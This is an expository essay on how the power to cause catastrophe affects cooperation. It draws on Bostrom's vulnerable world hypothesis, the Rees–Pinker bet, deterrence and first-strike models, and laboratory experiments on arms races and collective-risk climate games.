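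Bostrom estimates that making people nice enough to halve the apocalyptic residual would cut the Type 1 risk by only 5% or 10%. He reasons that we have little idea how many destroyers it would take to devastate civilisation. If one would be enough, or if it would take far more than exist, halving their number makes no difference. It helps only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old one, which is a narrow range when the plausible answers run from one person to thousands or more.

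Bostrom says it is an open question whether his hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

The physicist Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, expects N to grow because a deeper understanding of nature gives ordinary people more power to help and to harm. He thinks science will probably discover "recipes for ruin", which are simple, cheap instructions that a person with a typical education could follow to cause a catastrophe. He also thinks artificial superintelligence would speed up their discovery. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), Nielsen illustrates how such a recipe could go unsuspected by imagining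 a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, and would find the idea absurd until they learned enough chemistry to start one that consumed everything in its path.

Nielsen also takes the opposite view seriously. Over the past four centuries, individuals have gained far more power while violence between them has declined. Perhaps growing empathy, shared norms and better institutions have kept pace, so that the harm a person can do in practice has hardly changed. This is evidence that cooperation can grow with power, but it comes from a period in which hardly anyone could have ended civilisation. Even a much safer society still has some murders every year, and it could not survive a single use of a recipe for ruin.

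### Capable destroyers and the Rees–Pinker bet

In a public bet with the astronomer Martin Rees, the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that few people are eager for senseless destruction, and that only a fraction of them have the skill and discipline to engineer a deadly germ. *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), an article they wrote together, recounts this argument. A lone genius rarely achieves a great technical feat, and complex plots tend to fail through incompetence, defection or surveillance.

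Pinker's argument is strong while the necessary skills are rare, but it weakens as they spread. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. As a rough calculation, suppose the share is exactly one in a million, and that Sotos's 180,000 experienced authors all gained the means to end civilisation. If they were as likely as anyone else to belong to the residual, we should expect 0.18 members among them, or about a one-in-six chance of at least one. If ten million people had the means, we should expect ten.

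The calculation also assumes that skill and motive are unrelated. Years of scientific training may screen out most people who are deranged or impulsive, which would support Pinker's view, but someone might also acquire the skills in order to do harm. Rees replied that even one success is too many if the damage spreads around the world.

The bet was about a smaller disaster: Rees predicted that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period beginning no later than the end of 2020. Pinker bet $400 against him in 2017, with the winnings going to charity. Covid-19 then killed far more than a million people, but the terms excluded natural pandemics and nobody could say for certain where the virus came from. In January 2021 most experts thought it had jumped from animals, which would have made Pinker the winner, but the two men agreed to wait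 for better evidence.

According to the science writer Ridley, Rees and Pinker settled on a rule for their bet in 2022. Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two of 11 named public health agencies had stated that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. None had done so by early December 2024, and Ridley expected Rees to pay, though he believed that Rees had been right. Pinker told Ridley that he put the chance of a laboratory leak at 0.6, which meant he thought he had probably lost under the original terms. Pinker (2024), in *Betting men*, acknowledged that "my winning the bet does not resolve the scientific question".

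Even an undisputed result would have given us little evidence about the yearly risk. If such a disaster had a 5% chance each year, four years would pass without one about 81% of the time.

### Substitutes for cooperation

A group can lower its risk without anyone becoming more cooperative. It can limit how many agents have access to the weapon, which lowers N. It can also build defences that stop attacks, or become resilient enough to recover from them. If s is the chance that an attempt causes a catastrophe despite both, the yearly hazard is about N × q × s.

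The 10,000 agents who together make one attempt a year on average could restore their 90% chance of surviving a century by becoming a thousand times more restrained, by keeping the weapon from all but ten of them, or by stopping 999 of every 1,000 attempts. A tenfold improvement in each of the three would have the same effect. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) recommends layers of defence against biological weapons, after scientists showed that AI can help to create new viruses.

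The multiplication works only if one layer's failure doesn't make the others more likely to fail. A defence that stops 999 amateurs may still not stop an expert. Esvelt argues that vaccines and drugs which protect us against natural diseases will "fail miserably against a competent attacker", who can study them and design a germ to get around them. Sotos adds that, besides inventing a remedy, somebody has to detect the attack, identify the germ, and then test, manufacture and distribute perhaps billions of doses before the germ takes hold.

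Limits on access suit some technologies better than others. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines. Restrictions would do little against the bomb he imagines, because it is made from glass, metal and batteries, which are widely available. He also recommends developing protective technologies before the dangerous ones they protect against. But Nielsen points out that markets provide too little safety, since much of its benefit goes to people who haven't paid for it.

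When none of this is enough, Bostrom turns to policing. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a collar with cameras and microphones, and software alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. It would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. He deliberately leaves most of the objections aside. One of them is that whoever ran such a system could probably overrule or disarm everybody else. The world would then be safer, but it would have given up the decentralised power that was supposed to make its members cooperate.

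### When agents affect one another

The formula assumes that each agent's q is fixed and independent of the others, and neither assumption is realistic. Agents often share circumstances, such as a war, a fashionable ideology or a faulty safety procedure. Suppose that all 10,000 agents have the same q, but nobody knows whether it is 1 in 10 million or 1 in 100,000, and both are equally likely. The chance of surviving a century is 90% in the first case and almost zero in the second, so it is about 45% overall. Putting the average q into the formula gives less than 1%. Shared uncertainty therefore makes survival more likely than the formula implies for the same average q. Sotos presents his lifetimes as the best case for any given average q, which is true if agents differ from one another in known ways, but not if they share this uncertainty.

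One agent's actions can also change what the others do. Bostrom suggests that the first attack with an easily made bomb would give other people the idea, so attacks that each destroyed a single city might come in clusters. A near miss could instead frighten everyone into being more careful, a possibility Sotos leaves out. With more agents, there are also more people who might notice a plot and report it.

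Most importantly, each agent's q depends on how much harm the others could do to it, and fear can push q in either direction.

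## Two rivals: when greater power to harm deters and when it provokes

With only two rivals, we can work out whether fear makes an attack more or less likely. It depends on whether the attacker, the victim or both suffer the extra damage from deadlier weapons.

### Fights that cost more than the prize

The simplest case for restraint comes from biology. In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price asked why animals with dangerous horns or teeth so often settle disputes without using them, and their work led to the hawk–dove game. Two animals want a prize worth V. A hawk fights until it wins or suffers an injury, which reduces its payoff by C. A dove only makes threatening displays, and runs away if the other animal attacks. Two doves get V/2 each on average. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets V and the dove gets nothing. Two hawks have an even chance of victory or injury, so each gets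 (V − C)/2 on average.

A hawk gets V/2 more than a dove would when it meets a dove, but (C − V)/2 less than a dove would when it meets a hawk. If the loss from an injury (C) exceeds the value of the prize (V), these differences balance on average when the share of hawks is V/C, and the population settles at that share. The table shows the results for a prize of 10.

| Cost of an injury | Share of hawks | Encounters that end in a fight | Average payoff |
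|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 5 |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 20 | 50% | 25% | 2.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 1% | 4.5 |

Raising the harm from an injury from 20 to 100 cuts the share of hawks from 50% to 10%. Each fight does five times as much damage, but fights are 25 times rarer, so the animals do less harm in total. Their average payoff rises to 4.5, still short of the 5 they would get if they were all doves. Raising the harm from 0 to 10, however, makes everyone worse off, because fighting is still the better strategy and they all keep doing it. In this game, deadlier weapons produce restraint only once the harm from an injury exceeds the value of the prize.

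The same numbers apply to Dana and Piet if we read V/C as the chance that each of them chooses to fight. But they may also fight by mistake, and deadlier weapons don't make mistakes rarer. Deliberate fights do an average of V²/C of damage per encounter. If one encounter in a thousand also turns into a fight by accident, that adds C/1,000. When C is 100, the total is 1.1. When C is 10,000, deliberate fights do almost no damage, but accidents bring the total to 10. In this example, weapons do the least damage when C is about 316.

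### Harsher punishments and worse bargains

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, too, the worse mutual attack is for the players, the less weight (δ) they must place on the next round to sustain peace. Suppose a player gets 5 for attacking a peaceful opponent and 3 for mutual peace. As the payoff from mutual attack falls from 1 to −5 to −95, the minimum δ falls from 0.5 to 0.2 to 0.02.

A severe punishment can enforce a bad agreement as well as a good one. Suppose δ is 0.9 and Piet demands a payment from Dana in every round, threatening to fight for ever if she refuses. Her best alternative is to attack at once, which gives her 5 now and the payoff from mutual attack in every later round. If mutual attack gives her 1, this alternative is worth the same as getting 1.4 every round. Peace without the payment is worth 3 a round, so she will pay up to 1.6. If mutual attack gives her −5, she will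 pay up to 7, and if it gives her −95, she will pay up to 88, provided she has that much.

Piet's threat would hurt him as much as it hurt Dana, and she could make the same demand of him. Both extortionate bargains are equilibria, and so is the fair one. As the feud gets deadlier, fear of it can sustain a wider range of agreements, which gives the players more to disagree about. If each insists on their own preferred agreement, they may end up in the feud neither wanted. If one gives in, they cooperate enough, but perhaps on very unfair terms.

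### The householder and the burglar

Neither game gives a player any reason to hurry. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, considered situations where attacking first is an advantage. In his example, a householder takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, and the householder may shoot because he thinks the burglar expects him to. Schelling asked whether this "multiplier" effect could increase a small initial chance of attack, even if both people were rational and understood their predicament.

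Because of this concern, allowing more missiles can make an attack less likely, contrary to the usual view of disarmament, as Schelling (1980) pointed out in *The strategy of conflict*, first published in 1960. Suppose a surprise attack destroys 90% of the victim's missiles, and the victim needs ten left to retaliate effectively. If a treaty allows each side 50 missiles, only five survive, and an attacker can expect to avoid effective retaliation. If it allows 200, twenty survive. The higher limit therefore gives the rivals less reason to strike first, even though it lets them do each other more harm.

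Rivals can come to fear each other for several reasons. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025) illustrates three of them with ancient Greece. Sparta might have doubted what Athens really wanted, or mistaken a rash act by a junior Athenian commander for official policy. Athens might also have built ships without realising that Sparta saw them as a threat, in which case it would have seen no need to reassure anyone.

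### Why middling weapons can be the most dangerous

In *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, the economists Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008) worked out how much fear of attack a peace can withstand. In their model, two groups repeatedly choose whether to stay peaceful or attack, and any attack starts a war. A group's total payoff is F if it strikes first, W if both strike at once, and S if it is struck while peaceful, with F > W > S. The total value of lasting peace is L.

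If both groups know all the payoffs exactly, peace can last whenever L is at least F. The only motive that matters is the predatory one, the gain F − L from attacking an opponent who would have stayed peaceful. Each group can count on the other to keep to the peaceful equilibrium, so it doesn't matter how much a surprise attack would hurt the victim. More weapons on both sides make war worse even for the attacker, so F falls and peace becomes easier to keep.

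Strategic risk changes this. Suppose each group has a very accurate but slightly different estimate of what peace is worth, and attacks if its estimate is below some cut-off. A group whose estimate is exactly at the cut-off can't tell whether the other's is a little higher or a little lower. It therefore has to treat an attack as a 50–50 chance, however accurate the estimates are. Holding back is then worth (L + S)/2 on average, and attacking is worth (F + W)/2. So peace can last only if

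L > F + W − S.

The extra term, W − S, is the pre-emptive motive, the gain from attacking an opponent who is about to attack. This gain is always positive, so peace is harder to keep under strategic risk. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, mutual attack remains an equilibrium even when the condition for peace holds.

Suppose Dana and Piet have equal numbers of weapons and fight over a prize worth 10. In the benchmark model, each side's chance of winning is its share of all the weapons. A surprise attack multiplies the effective number of the attacker's weapons by 1.5 and halves the victim's, so the attacker wins 75% of the time. Without any damage, F is 7.5, W is 5 and S is 2.5.

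Now add some damage. In this invented example, five weapons or fewer do none, ten do 1 and fifteen or more do 20.

| Weapons on each side | Damage to a first striker | Damage to each if both strike | Damage to a surprised victim | Peace must be worth, with complete information | Peace must be worth, under strategic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 7.5 | 29 |
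| 30 | 20 | 20 | 20 | −12.5 | −10 |

Suppose peace is worth 20. With complete information, peace can last whether Dana and Piet have three, ten or thirty weapons each. Under strategic risk, it can last with three each but not with ten, because a surprise attack with ten weapons devastates the victim, whose reply then does little damage to the attacker. With thirty each, even a surprised victim's weakened reply does the full 20 of damage, so peace can last again.

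Chassang and Padro i Miquel show that this pattern is fairly general. If the pre-emptive motive is smallest when arsenals are very large, peace is easiest to sustain with arsenals of unlimited size, though intermediate ones may make it harder. They suggest that this could explain why nuclear weapons seem to have deterred the superpowers from fighting each other while semi-automatic rifles have fuelled civil wars in Africa. This is much less reassuring for rivals who are still arming, because building up from three weapons to thirty means passing through intermediate sizes such as ten. The model takes arsenals as given, so we can't use it to predict whether rivals would survive the build-up.

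The safety of large arsenals also depends on retaliation. If a surprise attack disabled all of the victim's weapons, a first striker would win the whole prize undamaged. To prevent a first strike, peace would then have to be worth 15 with three weapons each, 34 with ten and 15 again with thirty. The largest arsenals would be no safer than the smallest, which are almost harmless, although they could do far more damage.

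Limiting the harm of war can make peace easier or harder to keep. Suppose Olga promises to stop any war between Dana and Piet after a certain time. With complete information, a late rescue makes peace harder to keep, because it cuts short the long war that would have deterred an attacker. Under strategic risk, it also protects a surprised victim from the worst losses, so both sides have less reason to pre-empt. The promise helps if the victim's position would otherwise keep worsening relative to the attacker's. If the victim could recover and hit back, only an early rescue is likely to help.

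### When one side is stronger

With complete information, inequality always makes peace harder in this model, because the stronger side gains more by attacking. Under strategic risk, inequality can make peace easier. If Dana keeps her ten weapons and Piet has thirty, peace has to be worth only about 10.3 to survive, compared with 29 when they had ten each, so a peace worth 20 can survive.

The reason is that Dana can no longer achieve much by striking. Her pre-emptive motive falls from 21.5 to 1.5, since Piet's weapons will ruin her whether or not she fires at the same time. Piet would still lose a great deal in a surprise attack, but he has much less reason to expect one. In the unequal case, the condition for peace compares products:

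(L − F of Dana)(L − F of Piet) > (W − S of Dana)(W − S of Piet),

with L also greater than each side's F. When one side's pre-emptive motive is close to zero, the whole right-hand side becomes small.

But inequality makes peace safer only if the weaker side can still make conquest unprofitable. As Piet's advantage grows, his choice comes to depend on whether he would attack even if he felt perfectly safe. He expects to gain almost the whole prize of 10, minus any damage Dana's weapons could still do after a surprise attack. If she has ten weapons, they could do no damage, so Piet attacks whenever peace is worth less than 10 to him. If she has thirty, he would lose 20, so he prefers even a poor peace.

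### Taking land and daring the other side to fight

Instead of attacking Dana, Piet might exploit his power to harm her by occupying part of her field and leaving her to decide whether it is worth a war. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) models this kind of challenge. Two sides each hold part of a territory, and either may claim more. If only one does, the other can concede or fight. If both do, they are committed to incompatible claims and go to war. Making a challenge may itself harm a side or benefit it, for instance if a leader gains at home by looking tough. Each side knows how large this harm or benefit is for itself, but not for the other.

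A sensible challenger claims as much as the other side would give up without a fight. When war is more destructive, the other side will give up more, so a challenge is more tempting. But if both sides challenge, the resulting war is also worse. With equal rivals, the temptation outweighs this danger at first, so making war more destructive makes it more likely. Once war is so destructive that the other side would surrender everything, the challenger has nothing more to gain, and making war even more destructive makes it less likely.

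To see how large these effects might be, suppose each side holds half of a territory, values the whole at 1, and values any smaller share at its square root. Moving first raises the chance of victory by 10 percentage points, and the cost of a challenge is equally likely to be anything from −0.5 to 0.5. The chance of war is about 41% if war costs almost nothing, rises to 44% at a cost of 0.4, and falls to 25% at 0.8. As in the repeated game, fear reduces fighting but makes extortion easier. At a cost of 0.8, there is a 50% chance that one side will take the whole territory without a fight.

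The right response to a hostile rival depends on why it is hostile. In this model, when war would do little harm and moving first is a large advantage, each side is more likely to challenge the other if it expects to be challenged, so reassurance can keep the peace. When war would do great harm, each side is less likely to challenge if it expects to be challenged, because it wants to avoid war. A side then challenges because it is confident that the other will back down, so looking weak is dangerous.

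These results apply to land grabs that the victim can accept. Baliga and Sjöström note that if the players feared surprise attacks that led automatically to war, they could act aggressively out of fear even when war would do them great harm. A state that might face either danger has a hard choice, because toughness that discourages a land grab could provoke a pre-emptive strike.

Better defences can change behaviour on either side. Suppose Dana digs a modest shelter. If war is so destructive that she would still surrender the whole territory, the shelter makes her more willing to challenge Piet but does not discourage him from challenging her. If war is less destructive, so that she would insist on keeping some land, the shelter makes her concede less. This gives Piet less reason to challenge her and does not change her willingness to challenge him.

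The model also covers a weaker rival that is catching up. As the rival grows stronger, it becomes more likely to challenge, and the stronger side becomes less likely to do so. If the original division of land reflected the balance of strength, so that neither side had more reason to object to it, war becomes more likely at first. War becomes less likely once the rising side is strong enough, but mainly because the other side gives way.

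A declining power may also prefer to fight before its rival gets stronger. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) tested this in a bargaining experiment and found fewer preventive wars when the shift in power was smaller. High fighting costs almost eliminated them in some conditions.

Concern about the future can restrain both sides even without a threat of punishment. In a two-period example by Baliga and Sjöström, taking land in the first period gives the loser a stronger motive to take it back in the second. Players who ignore the future each make a challenge 20% of the time, so the chance of war is 4%. Players who value the future as much as the present make no challenges in the first period. In the second, because no later period follows, they behave like players who ignore the future.

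### The price of peace

These models leave out the cost of weapons. Bressler and colleagues include it in their model of attack and defence, and find that it can make peace less attractive than war. A state at peace has to keep paying for arms, whereas a state that has eliminated its only rival can stop.

Suppose each of two states has an income of 1 a year, spends 0.1 of it on arms and gets half the benefit from disputed issues worth 0.4. Victory would bring the other half, plus 0.3 a year from the loser's territory, and each year counts for 0.9 as much as the one before. The model spreads the cost of war evenly over all future years. Even certain victory is not worth having if that cost exceeds

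0.2 + 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.56 a year.

Bressler and colleagues call this the Pyrrhic victory condition. When it holds, neither state attacks, however easy attack is. But if the yearly arms bill were 0.3, the cost of war would have to exceed 0.74 for the condition to hold, because victory would save more money. So weapons can help keep the peace, but their expense also gives both states a reason to attack.

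Strong defence keeps arms spending low. It also removes the pre-emptive motive, because a state that expects an attack would rather wait for it than strike first. If a state also gains nothing by attacking a peaceful one, both states hold back whatever they expect the other to do. Strong offence may be better for welfare than an even balance, because wars tend to be short and decisive and extra arms make less difference to who wins. However, the welfare gain comes partly from having only one state left. One cited example is Japan, where more than a century of war between rival lords ended when three successive conquerors unified the country. Because unification ended decentralised power, the peace that followed doesn't support the idea that decentralised power produces peace.

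Rivals may even be able to keep the peace without weapons if war would destroy enough of what they want. *Self-Enforcing Peace Agreements that Preserve the Status Quo* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2021) models two sides that decide at the same time how much to arm and whether to declare war. If one side is unarmed, the other can win with a tiny force. When everything is open to seizure and both sides are equally rich, unarmed peace can last only if war would destroy at least half of their combined output. Otherwise an attacker would end up with more than the half it already had. If war would destroy three-quarters, unarmed peace can last despite some inequality, provided the poorer side has at least a quarter of the total.

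Greater destructiveness helps keep the peace here, because fighting ruins the prize for the winner as well as the loser. Inequality makes peace harder, because the poorer side has more to gain from seizing everything. It did not have this effect in the case of Dana's ten weapons and Piet's thirty.

### First strikes in the laboratory

Experiments confirm that people will attack out of fear alone. In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) had pairs of players earn money over many rounds. In any round, a player could "deactivate" the other, who then lost all previous earnings and most future ones and could no longer strike. The attacker gained only safety. Abbink and de Haan found no pure nastiness, but a strong fear of it led up to 80% of participants to strike. Mutual trust reduced the hostility considerably.

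Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, separated fear from spite more directly. They gave each of two players 1,500 yen and 60 seconds to press a button. Whoever pressed first paid 100 yen and cost the other player 1,000, and the victim could not retaliate. If neither pressed, both kept all their money. Almost half the participants attacked. When only one member of each pair had a working button, and so had nothing to fear, just one participant in 26 used it.

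The attackers in the two-button game may have been acting sensibly. If both players are equally fast, pressing the button is the better choice once the chance that the other will press it exceeds 18%. Almost half the players pressed it, so the attackers' fears were justified, but only because so many others were afraid too.

*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) describes a later version with 176 students, in which each player had 1,000 yen and an attack cost the victim only 500. Just 19.3% attacked. With these payoffs, attacking pays only if the chance that the other player will attack exceeds 33%, so those who attacked did worse on average than if they had waited. The lower attack rate fits the theory that a weapon which hurts only its victim becomes more provocative as it becomes more damaging, but it is weak evidence because the two experiments also differed in other ways,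 such as the time limit and the starting money. People were also more peaceful than the theory of strategic risk would predict. Peace was worth less than F + W − S in both versions, by 350 yen in the earlier one and 100 yen in the later one, yet most students in the later one held back.

Neither version of the button game let victims retaliate. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) added retaliation in *Arms Races and Conflict*. In each of twelve rounds, players could buy one "rocket" for a dollar. A player with more rockets could safely destroy the other's earnings, but if both had the same number, a strike ruined both players. Standard game theory predicts that players will neither buy rockets nor strike, since both cost money and bring no profit.

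In the basic version, 13 of 29 pairs ended with a strike, always by a player who had more rockets. Twelve pairs stayed exactly level by buying a rocket in every round, and none of them fought. In the other 17, one player gained a lead at some point, and nine of those players struck immediately. This is good evidence that people hold back when an attack would ruin the attacker too. Keeping the peace was expensive, though. Players in the peaceful pairs spent an average of A$10.38 on rockets, while a round's earnings were between A$1.70 and A$3.40.

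When one player started half a rocket ahead, so that the two could never be equal, 21 of 30 pairs ended with a strike. Small leads seem to have been the most dangerous. Fifteen of the 21 strikes happened when the players were only half a rocket apart, while seven of the nine peaceful pairs kept a gap of at least one and a half rockets. We would expect this pattern if a large advantage makes the stronger player feel safe. But the players chose how many rockets to buy, so the pairs with large gaps may have been more peaceful to begin with.

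In another version, players couldn't see how many rockets their opponents had, and only three of 29 pairs had a strike. Although uncertainty about an opponent's intentions can cause an attack, not knowing their strength seems to have prevented many here, because nobody could be sure of surviving one. In 16 pairs, one player had an advantage at some point without knowing it, and none of these pairs fought. All three strikes destroyed both players, and one attacker later admitted pressing the button by mistake.

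## Many agents facing one shared catastrophe

Dana can deter Piet because she can hit back at him in particular. A catastrophe that strikes everyone harms those who paid to prevent it as much as those who didn't. Suppose the three neighbours' bombs are now so large that one explosion would destroy all three farms, each worth 100. Every unguarded bomb has a 10% chance of going off by accident, and a guard to prevent this costs 12. Guarding her own bomb saves Dana at most 10, so she doesn't pay, although it could save the three of them up to 30 in total. Piet and Olga reason the same way. All three therefore face a 27% chance of losing their farms, when they would have been safe if each had paid 12 for a guard.

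Economists call this kind of safety a public good because people benefit whether or not they paid for it. Those who benefit without paying are free-riding. A worse catastrophe can overcome the temptation to free-ride. If an explosion cost each neighbour 150, a guard would save its buyer at least 12.15 whatever the others did, so each of the three would hire one.

### The collective-risk dilemma

Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) studied the problem experimentally in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change*. Six players start with €40 each and give €0, €2 or €4 to a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches €120, they keep whatever they have left. Otherwise, they all lose it with probability p.

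Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, a study of how AI models play this game, worked out its equilibria. Suppose the other five players give €20 each, or €100 in total. A sixth who gives the missing €20 keeps €20 for certain. If she gives nothing, she keeps €40 with probability 1 − p. Giving is at least as good only if

20 ≥ 40(1 − p), or p ≥ 1/2.

Dividing the burden unequally doesn't help when the risk, p, is below 1/2. No player gains by giving more than €40p to reach the target, so six players will give at most €240p, which is less than the €120 needed.

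Giving nothing is an equilibrium for every p below 1. If nobody else gives, one player's entire €40 can't reach the target, so anything she gives is wasted. Higher risk therefore makes cooperation possible without making it certain, as Milinski's results confirm.

| Risk (p) | Average left if nobody gives | Left if everyone gives €20 | Most a player would give to reach the target | Groups that reached it |
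|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €36 | €20 | €4 | 0 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 90% | €4 | €20 | €36 | 5 of 10 |

The groups facing a 10% risk were right not to reach the target, since doing so would have cost more than it was worth. The five groups that failed at 90% risk are more worrying, because reaching the target was worth €16 more to each player than everyone giving nothing.

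Greater danger gives the players more to argue about, because more ways of dividing the contributions can hold. At a risk of 50%, the only division that can hold is €20 each. At 90%, three players might pay €36 each and a fourth €12, while the other two pay nothing. Unless failure is certain to bring disaster, whoever gives less than the others can expect to end up with more, whether or not the group succeeds. Each player would therefore like to be the one who holds out, as in the extortionate bargains between Dana and Piet.

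### Promises and unequal wealth

Milinski's players couldn't discuss the game with each other. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, ran a version with 240 students and a 50% risk, in which some groups could announce non-binding plans. A computer made the payments for the first three rounds, during which everyone in equal groups paid €2 a round, while in unequal groups three players paid €4 and the other three paid nothing.

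Without announcements, five of ten equal groups reached the target but only two of ten unequal ones did. With announcements, seven equal groups and six unequal ones reached it. There were so few groups that chance could explain some of these differences, but inequality would make cooperation harder. The poor players had €28 left after three rounds. Giving €2 in each of the remaining seven would leave them €14, the same amount they could expect on average if everyone stopped giving. They had no financial reason to cooperate unless the rich paid more.

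Rich players in successful groups gave an average of €3.17 in the first round they controlled, compared with €2.06 in groups that failed. Afterwards, 90% of the poor players but only 62% of the rich agreed that the rich should have contributed more.

### When nobody knows how much is enough

All these players knew that €120 would save them. People who share a danger in real life usually don't know how much caution is enough, and that uncertainty matters more than uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be.

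Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, compared the two kinds of uncertainty in an experiment with 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten cheap chips, at €0.10 each, and up to ten expensive ones, at €1 each. Each chip contributed earned every player in the group €0.05, but if the group contributed fewer chips than a threshold, every player lost a large sum. Players first announced how much they thought the group should contribute and how much they planned to contribute themselves, but they could then contribute a different amount.

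In the basic version, the threshold was 150 chips and the loss was €15. In another, the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. In the remaining two, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and the loss was known in one and unknown in the other.

Eighteen of the 20 groups that knew the threshold avoided disaster, including all ten that didn't know the size of the loss. Of the 20 groups that didn't know the threshold, 16 contributed so little that disaster was certain. The other four had at least an 80% chance of it.

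To see why, suppose the threshold is 150 chips and nine players have contributed 135. The tenth can prevent the disaster by adding 15 chips, which costs her €6. That is worth paying to avoid a loss of €15, or one that might be as low as €10. Her contribution decides the outcome, so uncertainty about the size of the loss hardly affects her choice.

When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, a single chip is unlikely to determine whether the group reaches it. Each chip after the hundredth reduces the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the contributor. With the ordinary return of €0.05, the contributor gains €0.20 from an expensive chip that costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the group, so the players are again in a prisoner's dilemma, where each wants the others to contribute but does better by not contributing.

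Players who didn't know the threshold were also less honest about what they would give. They proposed higher targets than players in the basic version, averaging 166 chips instead of 152, but their groups contributed only about half as much. Most gave less than they had pledged, whereas 98% of players who knew the threshold gave at least what they had pledged. Two groups that knew the threshold failed, each because one person gave far less than promised.

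A small amount of uncertainty need not be fatal. Contributing enough to be completely safe is an equilibrium if

loss from disaster ≥ net cost of an expensive chip × width of the range.

Here the loss is €15 and the net cost is €0.95, so cooperation should be possible if the range is narrower than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this with 500 students, again in groups of ten, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014).

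| Possible thresholds | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Chances of the other groups | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | None | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | At least 30% | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 7% for one group, none for the rest | 18% |

Behaviour changed about where the theory predicted. The formula also implies that a worse disaster can offset greater uncertainty. With a range of 100 chips, cooperation would become an equilibrium if the loss rose to €95, roughly three times what each player had, although contributing nothing would still be an equilibrium too.

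Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that fear of disaster is often not enough and that treaties need other incentives. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries that stay out. Trade restrictions can target free-riders, whereas ozone loss also harms the countries that cooperate.

### The chance of making the difference

Rational calculation isn't the only way that cooperation could spread. Santos and Pacheco (2011), in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy*, modelled a population whose members tend to copy whoever is doing best. They form groups of N, and a cooperator gives up a fraction c of their wealth. Unless at least M members of a group cooperate, all of them lose their wealth with probability r. Cooperation gains ground when

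r × (chance that exactly M − 1 of the other members cooperate) > c.

The term in brackets is the chance of being pivotal, meaning that one's own contribution determines whether the effort succeeds. A contribution is probably futile when very few people cooperate, and probably unnecessary when nearly everyone does.

In groups of six that need three cooperators to each give a tenth of their wealth, this produces a tipping point. If failure always leads to disaster, cooperation spreads once about 12% of the population cooperates and settles at about 74%. If the risk of disaster is 50%, cooperation needs about 20% to spread and settles at 63%. If the risk is 25%, cooperators always die out. In a finite population, random mistakes can push cooperation past the tipping point, so when the risk is high, most people cooperate most of the time.

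Larger groups do worse because each member is less likely to be pivotal. If half the members must cooperate, the chance of being pivotal can be as high as 44% in a group of four, but never above 12% in a group of 48. Santos and Pacheco infer that many local agreements may work better than one world summit. However, each group in their model has its own target and disaster. Local agreements are much less promising when one group's failure would also destroy the groups that succeeded.

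The risk stays fixed in this model, but in practice it depends partly on what people do. *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games* (2026) lets risk, the cost of cooperating and the level of cooperation affect one another. Cooperation can then be stable even at low risk, provided it costs very little. But the population can always end up with everyone free-riding and the risk at its maximum.

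De Jaegher (2020), in *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games*, found that cooperation can be harder to sustain when success requires an intermediate number of cooperators than when it requires nearly everyone. Suppose groups have seven members and cooperating costs 35% of the benefit of success. Cooperation can last if success takes two, six or all seven cooperators, but not if it takes three, four or five, because one member's choice then too rarely decides whether the group succeeds.

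If all seven must cooperate, though, cooperation spreads only when about 84% of the population is already cooperating. A weapon that lets any one member destroy everyone requires restraint from all of them, so each member has a strong reason to hold back if the others do, but almost none if someone else is going to use it anyway.

### Common enemies and weakest links

Whether a shared danger unites people also depends on how its targets are determined. In *Cooperation and the common enemy effect*, De Jaegher and Hoyer (2012) consider players who share something valuable, which they all lose if an attack hits an undefended player. The attack can come from a natural disaster, which strikes at random, or from an intelligent enemy who looks for an undefended player.

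Suppose Dana and Piet share a reservoir worth either 15 or 30 to each of them, and defending one's own side costs 10. The table gives Dana's payoffs.

| Value | Where the attack comes | Both defend | Only Dana defends | Only Piet defends | Neither defends | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | A random side | 5 | −2.5 | 7.5 | 0 | Neither defends |
| 15 | An undefended side | 5 | −10 | 0 | 0 | Both defend or neither does |
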